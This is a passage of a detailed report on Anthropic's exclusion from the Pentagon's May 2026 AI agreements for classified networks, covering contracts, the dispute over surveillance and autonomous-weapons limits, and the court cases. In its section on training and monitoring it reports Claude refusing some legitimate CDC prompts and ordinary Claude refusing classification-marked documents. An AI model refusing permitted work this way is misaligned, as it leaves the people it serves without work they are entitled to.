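# Anthropic's absence from the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements on AI for classified networks

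## Anthropic's work for the Pentagon before the dispute

On May 1, 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) announced agreements with seven companies to run their AI systems on its classified networks. DW listed them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Oracle joined within hours, bringing the total to the eight reported in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Anthropic was not among them, although its model Claude was already running on those networks. In a complaint reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company described Claude as the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and reportedly the only one on its classified systems.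 Anthropic said in February that it would prefer to keep serving the Pentagon, provided that its contract still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon would not accept these two limits and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that someone could use a supplier's product to sabotage or manipulate government systems. Such a finding allows the government to exclude the supplier.

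The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse supply most of the dates:

- June 2024: Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's marketplaces for government buyers.
- November 2024: Intelligence and defense agencies start using Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor.
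- March 2025: The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security customers.
- July 14, 2025: The Pentagon announces agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- Fall 2025: The Pentagon asks Anthropic for an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use Claude for anything the law allows.
- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
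- February 24–26: Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses.
- February 27: President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk designation.
- March 4–5: Anthropic receives the formal letters, and the Pentagon's chief information officer orders its products off Pentagon systems within 180 days.
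- March 9: Anthropic sues in the federal district court in San Francisco (the California case) and petitions the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (the Washington case).
- March 26: Judge Rita Lin grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the California case.
- April 8: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation while it hears the Washington case.
- May 1: The Pentagon announces the classified-network agreements.
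- August 27: Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, two judges to one.
- October 13: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

That petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up.

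### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic is an American AI developer. Its founders set it up as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that mean to serve a public purpose as well as make money. They describe AI safety as the reason the company exists. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, a program that learns patterns in language from huge amounts of text and answers a user's typed request (the prompt) with text or computer code. Given access to other software, Claude can also work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Such models make mistakes, and the risk grows with less human supervision.

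In June 2024, Anthropic made Claude available to government buyers through Amazon's marketplaces for customers with strict security requirements. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the company also announced exceptions to its general usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns.

Anthropic moved into classified work that November through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. The partnership put Claude in a Palantir system that runs on Amazon's cloud and is rated Impact Level 6, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Impact Levels are the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems. Level 6 systems can hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret, as *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* explains. The partners advertised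 Claude for fairly ordinary office work: processing large amounts of data, reviewing documents, and helping officials decide quickly while leaving the decision to them.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic supplied a model and other companies supplied the accredited systems around it. Soldiers and analysts usually used Claude through those companies' products, the best known of which is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data and targeting platform. The companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so its terms reached much of the Pentagon indirectly. A large part of Anthropic's military business also depended on these contractors, who themselves depended on the Pentagon.

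In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through the same partner platforms. Ordinary Claude may refuse to work on a document because it carries classification markings, which limits its use in intelligence work. Anthropic trained the Gov models to refuse such documents less often, and they can analyze papers marked "Top Secret", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), which made the product public that June, also listed better command of languages and dialects important to security agencies and better reading of cybersecurity data. The uses it suggested included threat assessment, strategic planning and "operational support".

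The government vetted both Anthropic and its software. After 18 months of checks, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which permits a firm to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the civilian government, authorized Claude for work at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. FedRAMP is the federal program for certifying cloud services. In August the GSA and Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

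Both limits were in force throughout. The Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk in Anthropic before March 2, 2026, and that, outside the later talks over usage terms, the company had heard only praise from its government customers about Claude's performance. This weakens any claim that the limits were dangerous in themselves, since the Pentagon knew about them when it cleared the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in his March 2 memo that the risk had started out as potentially manageable and had grown during the negotiations because of how the company behaved. The clearance came before those negotiations, so it can't settle this later government argument either way.

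### The agreements of July 2025

Anthropic did most of this work through partners until the summer of 2025. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards directly to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. DefenseScoop had reported OpenAI's award, for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains", a month earlier. Anthropic's two-year agreement was a "prototype other transaction agreement", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but binding instrument that lets the Pentagon fund research and prototypes without all the rules of an ordinary contract. The Pentagon had not promised to spend the full $200 million.

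Neither side published much about what the money would buy. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) revealed more. The outlet had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily blacked out. They cover the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments.

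The companies agreed to build prototype tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. They also took on a good deal of work that looks more like consulting. An information-sharing provision in all four agreements let the Pentagon brief the companies on its missions, on threats and on its plans for adopting AI. It could also give them benchmark datasets, which test how well a model does on military tasks. In return, the companies would comment on Pentagon strategy and report on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy experts would join officers in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology.

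All four also took on "risk forecasting", which meant warning the Pentagon about dangers that their own next models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the job. She has a point about incentives, but the developers are often the only people who have seen an unreleased model, so the Pentagon would want to hear from them even if it also paid someone else to check.

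In all four contracts, the Pentagon said it hoped to refine the models for problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, argued that companies that had signed up to this were in no position to boast of firm red lines on autonomous weapons, and that the papers cast doubt on the limits they say they set. The wording alone doesn't fully support her argument, because an autonomous system need not be a weapon, and Anthropic's limit covered lethal autonomous warfare, not autonomy in general. But later versions of the contracts added deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out, so the released papers can't show how close any of the work came to that limit. They do show that Anthropic was a willing military supplier, on much the same footing as the rivals that later replaced it.

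### Training, monitoring and usage policy

Anthropic restricts what people do with Claude in three ways, and much of the later argument came from running them together.

Anthropic limits what its models do partly through training, which makes them tend to follow certain values and decline certain requests. These tendencies stay in the model wherever a customer installs it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave the example that Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He also described the "constitution", a set of written principles that Anthropic uses in training, including respect for privacy and political freedom. Claude Gov's training differs from the commercial version's, most clearly in the handling of classified material, but Anthropic did not remove the safety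 training.

On commercial Claude, safeguards separate from the model watch for activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's live monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy is a contract term that lists what customers promise not to do. For the Pentagon, this list kept getting shorter. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let Claude Gov customers use Claude for cyber operations with a human in the loop, when they had previously used it only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans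 or lethal autonomous warfare.

Those two limits existed only in the contract. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. If an officer had used Claude Gov to sift through bulk data on Americans, that would have breached the terms, but Anthropic could not have stopped it and would probably have learned of it from press reports, if at all. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) made this central to the company's defense, arguing that it could not hold a veto over military operations that it could neither see nor stop.

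The government's better argument is that a model trained to respect privacy might refuse a surveillance task whatever the contract permits. Anthropic acknowledged in the brief that it can influence its models before deployment. The D.C. Circuit emphasized this argument and added that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such case, from 2025, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation, but it does show that trained refusals can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work. As a check, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before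 approving it for use.

### Earlier friction with the Trump administration

Anthropic's relations with the White House were bad well before the contract talks soured. In January 2025 Amodei called Stargate, an AI investment project Trump had promoted, "chaotic", and he opposed Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. That spring Anthropic lobbied Congress against a measure to bar states from regulating AI, and Semafor reported that Trump officials resented its hiring of several people from the Biden administration. By September its usage policy had brought it into conflict with the administration over surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it. Amodei published a rebuttal, and in December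 he met Trump officials and senators to try to repair relations. How much this history influenced the Pentagon is disputed. In a memo to his staff on February 27, 2026, later published by The Information, Amodei attributed the company's treatment partly to its failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. The D.C. Circuit, however, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on regulation.

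## The agreements of May 1, 2026

The Pentagon announced the agreements on the morning of Friday, May 1, in a short press release under its newer name, the War Department. The first version named seven companies. A few hours later, the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, posted on X that Oracle had joined, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon then updated the release to name eight companies.

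Under the agreements, the companies would deploy their AI "for lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon described the benefits only in general terms, saying that the AI would help combine data faster, make situations clearer and support decisions in warfighting, intelligence and office work. It also wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", in which a customer can't replace a supplier without great cost or disruption.

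The only usage figures in the release were for GenAI.mil, a separate, unclassified platform where staff can chat with commercial AI models. The Pentagon had opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It was intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. By May, over 1.3 million people had used it, typing tens of millions of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of agents (programs that use a model to work through a task in several steps). That is about 40% of the intended users in five months, which is fast for an organization this size. But they averaged somewhere between 15 and 75 prompts each, so many of them can't have used it much. The Pentagon also said in the release that GenAI.mil had cut many tasks "from months to days", but gave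 no example.

### What each company supplies

Three of the eight agreements were already known. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) listed OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as companies that had previously agreed to classified use.

| Company | Main contribution | Classified AI agreement known before May 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models behind ChatGPT | Yes |
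| Google | Gemini models | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok models, from xAI | Yes |
| Nvidia | Nemotron open models | No |
| Reflection | Open models, still in development | No |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud | No |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | No |
| Oracle | Cloud | No |

SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, is on the list because of xAI, the AI developer that makes Grok. Elon Musk founded both companies and has since merged them. xAI signed its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon under its own name, but sources use several names for the combined business. Curry wrote "SpaceX through xAI", Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) used "SpaceXAI", and by August DefenseScoop was attributing Grok to "Starshield AI", a name taken from Starshield, SpaceX's brand for government work.

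Although new to this set of agreements, the cloud companies had already done classified work. They supply secure data centers and the software for running models in them, and Amazon's cloud already hosted Claude. Oracle (2026) said it had ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, with services up to top secret and beyond. It promised that the Pentagon could run "any model" on its infrastructure.

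Nvidia makes the chips that many AI developers use, but its agreement centers on Nemotron, a family of models intended for agents, TechSpot reported. These are open models, which customers can download, inspect and modify. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up, also plans to make open models. Three weeks after the announcement, Reflection had still not released a frontier model to the public, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), so the Pentagon had signed it largely on its prospects.

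Michael called open models an important new direction for the Pentagon. He said that Chinese ones had "infiltrated" many companies and that he wanted an American alternative. Open models are also relevant to the dispute with Anthropic, although Michael did not make that connection. A customer with its own copy of a model can retrain it to refuse fewer requests and does not need the developer to keep supplying it. The developer can still attach conditions to the license, but the customer has much less reason to worry about the developer interfering with the model during a military operation.

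### What the Pentagon did not disclose

The Pentagon released none of the contracts and gave no prices or start dates. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon also did not say whether the companies would be paid. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the eight companies were under contract and others were still finalizing the details. It was unclear whether all eight had security authorization to run on classified networks. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon for more information for its article *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* and got no reply.

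Given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the most important omission from the release was any account of limits on use. It contains only the phrase "lawful operational use", which people interpreted in quite different ways. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, thought it smart to put those words up front because they acknowledged public anxiety about military AI. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* identified the phrase as the standard Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought over.

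Kahn may be right about the intention, but the phrase gives the public very little protection, because the military must obey the law regardless of its contracts. Such a phrase can prevent a supplier from imposing its own list of forbidden uses, which is why the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to accept it.

Individual contracts could contain more than the May release described. Axios reported on April 29 that OpenAI and Google had both accepted an "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work but claimed to have kept the two limits Anthropic had insisted on. Outsiders could not check this claim from the release. By September, The Intercept had used its lawsuit to obtain one contract covering OpenAI's deployment on classified networks and was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other contractors.

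### Officials' remarks about Anthropic

The release does not mention Anthropic, but Michael discussed the company on CNBC the same day. He said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the partner in question "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". It had therefore found several suppliers of open models, proprietary models and infrastructure, and would use each model for what it did best. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026) reports that Michael also said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, and that government departments had six months or more to move off its models because the change was complicated. He added that the Pentagon had already deployed models from OpenAI and xAI and was comparing them with what it had used before.

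Michael's point about reliance is a good one, whoever was right in the dispute. He made the case more fully in September, saying that depending on one model would have been a mistake even without a quarrel (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The lead in AI changes every month or so, and soldiers could have been stuck with a model that had fallen behind. Kahn called the wider choice "long overdue". She said users learn sooner where each model is weak when they can compare several models' answers, and credited Anthropic with opening the way for the others on classified networks.

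But this is no reason to leave out Anthropic, since adding it to the eight companies would have made the group more diverse. The eight are also less independent of one another than they appear. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which agreed in June to rent computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029. Reflection's models may be a real alternative to Grok for the Pentagon's users, but Reflection relies on SpaceX, which makes Grok, for computing power.

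Michael called Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet released to the public, "a separate national security moment". Mythos is unusually good at finding security holes in software, and he said the whole government would have to strengthen its networks against what such a model could do.

Elsewhere in the administration, attitudes toward Anthropic had softened. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) noted that Trump had said the week before that the company was "shaping up". Axios reported on April 29 that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and take on Anthropic's new models. Two weeks earlier, an official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had said there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. The May 1 list therefore did not represent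 the settled view of the whole administration.

### Why Anthropic was missing

Anthropic's absence has three plausible explanations: a legal bar, the company's refusal of the "any lawful use" clause, and a deliberate signal from the Pentagon. All three could be true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. On May 1, Judge Lin's injunction in the California case was blocking the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 designation was in force because the D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend it. Axios reported that month that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government while the litigation continued. In September, Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk because the D.C. Circuit had not granted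 an injunction. The designation may be enough to explain Anthropic's absence, since the Pentagon could hardly invite the company onto its classified networks while telling a court that its software might be a means of sabotage.

The designation doesn't fully explain Anthropic's absence, though, because the Pentagon had imposed it and could have withdrawn it at any time. The bar also seems not to have been absolute in practice, since the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos that spring.

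Winning in both courts would not have put Anthropic on the list either, since no order required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin (2026) wrote that her injunction "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products" and does not prevent a move to other suppliers, as long as the Pentagon complies with its regulations, the statutes and the Constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that she also wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. The agreements with Anthropic's competitors were a step toward ending the Pentagon's use of Claude.

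When the Pentagon announced the new suppliers on May 1, it was still using Claude on classified networks, mainly through Maven. A source told Axios that the Pentagon was using Claude under older terms of service, which both sides considered too restrictive, and was not receiving the latest updates.

Anthropic's refusal of the clause explains more of its absence than the designation does. After Hegseth's January order, a company that refused the clause could not expect a new contract, even without being designated a risk. The timing supports this, since Amodei publicly refused before Hegseth announced the designation. The release also praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for Pentagon missions, which is roughly what Anthropic had declined to do. Axios noted two days before the agreements that the core dispute would remain even if the Pentagon lifted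 the designation, and the D.C. Circuit concluded in September that the refusal was the reason for the exclusion.

If OpenAI and Google are right that their agreements respect the same two limits, the Pentagon was willing to accept those limits in some form. In that case, the obstacle to an agreement with Anthropic was something narrower, perhaps the exact wording, who would decide what counted as a breach, or the poor relationship between the two sides. The contracts might settle this, but the government has released few of them.

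The evidence for a deliberate signal is circumstantial. The Pentagon combined three agreements that were already public with five newer ones, some of them unfinished, producing a long list from which Anthropic was conspicuously absent. The announcement came two days after Axios reported on the White House's efforts to bring Anthropic back, and Michael then complained on television about an uncooperative partner. MeriTalk reported that he said at the Politico Security Summit that the Pentagon would not use Anthropic as a vendor, despite the government's interest in Mythos. His statement sounds more like a decision than a legal constraint. Lin had written in March that the government's measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic".

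None of this is very convincing. Lin was writing about measures the government had taken weeks before the May agreements. Government departments often bundle announcements, and the Pentagon had reason enough for this one apart from Anthropic, because it needed replacements for Claude and wanted to show that it had them. Michael may well have been glad to send a message to other suppliers. That could explain how the Pentagon presented the agreements, but Anthropic would have been missing from them anyway.

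### Deployments since May

Federal News Network reported on May 1 that federal users widely considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors', and that military users had been slow to give them up. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

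Michael told reporters that by September 10 about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that everything on Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven users had been trying ChatGPT and Grok, and that they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had obvious reasons to say so. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the Pentagon was not getting updates to Claude in April and may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

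Less is public about the other companies' classified work. Nvidia has announced that Palantir will bring Nvidia's Nemotron models to US agencies on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to unsecured networks. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presents this as a way for agencies to keep control of their data and the models. Oracle obtained a separate agreement in July, worth nearly $7 billion over up to ten years, which the Department of War's *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (2026) describes as a way to consolidate software purchases. That figure is not the price of the May deal, which is undisclosed.

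On the unclassified side, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Pentagon officials had said in December that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would join Gemini there. The dispute ended the plan for Claude, and the other two took longer than expected. OpenAI was aiming for early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until August 31. Both are cleared only for sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon expects people to use its version of ChatGPT mostly for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in its AI office, has said that the Pentagon also wants to extend GenAI.mil to Impact Levels 6 and 7.

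How useful these models are depends partly on what the Pentagon connects them to. One official told DefenseScoop in September that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the GenAI.mil platform rather than its models, saying it offered no way for other software to call a model, no access to an email inbox and no way to build agents. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of thousands of agents reported in the May release, unless the Pentagon was counting something much simpler, such as saved instructions for a chatbot.

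## The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told the company that it would first have to drop every usage restriction and accept the "any lawful use" clause, which would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but would not drop the two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

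Emil Michael had taken over the Pentagon's AI work that August and disliked the contracts he inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found 25 pages of things he couldn't do with Anthropic's model, including planning a missile or bomb strike, and that the contract would have suited an insurance company better. He began renegotiating with every AI supplier. The 25 pages describe where the talks with Anthropic started. By the end, SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic said it was asking for only the two limits.

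### From the first emails to the January memorandum

Michael and Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. The two sides also met on December 4, and their accounts of that meeting differ sharply. Michael had been testing Anthropic's terms against hypothetical emergencies. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, and an AI system aims a laser at them because people can't react fast enough. He said Anthropic's team was willing to make an exception for that. In another, hypersonic missiles are on their way and the military has 90 seconds to act. According to Michael, the company replied that this might be an exception too, but that he should call each time he needed one.

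*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the reply outraged Michael. Anthropic called his version "patently false". He answered that 20 people in the room could confirm it, and he repeated the claim in a court declaration. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even in Michael's version, the phone call came up because Anthropic was offering to bend its terms, and the company could not have switched Claude off if nobody called. Still, Michael was right to want the matter settled in the contract, because a commander with 90 seconds to act shouldn't have to wonder whether he is about to breach it.

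Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's position on January 9 in a Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models free of usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications", and told procurement officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order applied to all suppliers and did not name Anthropic. He also rejected models with ideological "tuning" in the same paragraph, which came under a heading promising "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism".

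Other parts of the memorandum help explain Anthropic's unease, since the company's objection to autonomous weapons was that its model made mistakes. Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and he told Michael's office to set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not found in a statute. He also wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means using models that don't reliably do what people intend. There is a case for hurrying if other countries are hurrying too. One of his seven priority projects would build AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

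The talks had stalled, partly because Amodei fell ill in December, according to Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*. Michael wrote on January 14 that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a revised position. Amodei replied the next day, defending both limits in detail. He said they reflected knowledge of the product, including the unusual cases in which it fails, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

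Michael did not accept this. He wrote that the limits were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also told Amodei that the Pentagon drew no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which ruled out a compromise that would permit autonomous missile defense and ban other autonomous weapons. On February 15, Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings and emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent had perhaps "gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the opening of that email.

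Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael accused Anthropic of leaking the negotiations to win over OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked Trump. Financial disclosures show that Michael held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. That is a reason to read his accounts with some care, though Hegseth took the same position.

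### The February ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, that none of them had raised these concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

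He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies to supply what national defense requires.

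Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated his company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Those two concerns are compatible, since a military that depends on a product has good reason to worry that its supplier might withhold it. But the designation would remove Claude from military systems, while the Defense Production Act would keep it there with fewer restrictions. It's hard to see why an official who feared sabotage would consider invoking the Act. The threats make more sense as bargaining, with Hegseth naming whatever might persuade Anthropic to sign.

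The deadline also gave Anthropic only three days, much less time than Hegseth's own memorandum, which gave officials until July 8 to change the contracts. Michael would say, fairly, that the company had already had three months of what he called "knockdown, drag-out negotiations".

The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the language made "virtually no progress" on the main issues. Amodei complained to Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". On February 26 he published his refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. If the Pentagon chose another supplier, he said, Anthropic would help with the move and keep Claude available in the meantime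 on the terms it had proposed.

### Surveillance with purchased data

Amodei's main example of surveillance was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

Suppose an intelligence agency within the Pentagon buys a year of phone location records from a data broker. Each row holds an advertising ID, a place and a time, but no name. The phone's usual location at night is probably its owner's home, and property records may supply the owner's name. Weekday rows show where the owner works, and others show visits to a mosque, a clinic or a demonstration. If the agency also buys browsing records tied to the same ID, it can see what the owner reads.

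An analyst might compile one person's profile by hand in two hours. At that rate, profiling ten million people would take 20 million hours, or about 10,000 analysts working for a year. The two-hour figure is a guess, but the job would be impractical for human staff at any plausible rate. A language model could do much of it automatically, including parts that used to need a human reader, such as inferring someone's opinion of the government from their posts. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Amodei said that analyzing purchased data in bulk "isn't illegal" and hadn't been useful before AI.

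Current law forbids some of what people think of as mass surveillance. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally require a judge's approval before the government targets an American's calls or emails. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal files on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include law enforcement. The Pentagon's intelligence units also have internal rules on collecting and keeping information about Americans, but the executive branch can rewrite those rules.

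None of this clearly stops an agency from buying location history that it would need a warrant to demand. *Carpenter* dealt with records the government had compelled a company to produce. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for commercial data. The House passed a bill in 2024 to close this gap, but it did not pass the Senate. So in the example, the agency could buy the records, join them and search the profiles without a judge's approval. An "any lawful use" clause would probably allow all of this, while Anthropic's limit would forbid it.

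Anthropic also worried about accidents. Amodei told Michael that a model used for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst might ask an AI agent to trace a foreign suspect's contacts and get back files on several hundred Americans who once stayed at the same hotel.

Michael thought all this was a distraction. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so it was "sort of nuts" for one of them to tell the Pentagon it couldn't. He also said that mass surveillance was a matter for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and that the Pentagon didn't want to intrude on anyone's privacy. His charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, though an AI company can't put people on a watch list or arrest them. His second argument is weaker, because surveillance is a central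 part of the work of two Pentagon agencies, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Pentagon said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance. If so, it would have lost little by accepting the ban, unless the ban also covered something it did want to do. One possible example is its use of commercial data to tune its AI systems and build better intelligence profiles, which Pirate Wires reported. A contract that bans "mass" surveillance without defining it could leave an officer unsure whether such work is allowed, and Fortune suggested that the disagreement might come down to definitions like this. That uncertainty is a reason to define the term better rather than rely on "lawful", since both sides agreed that the law permits bulk purchases of data.

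### Full autonomy and Directive 3000.09

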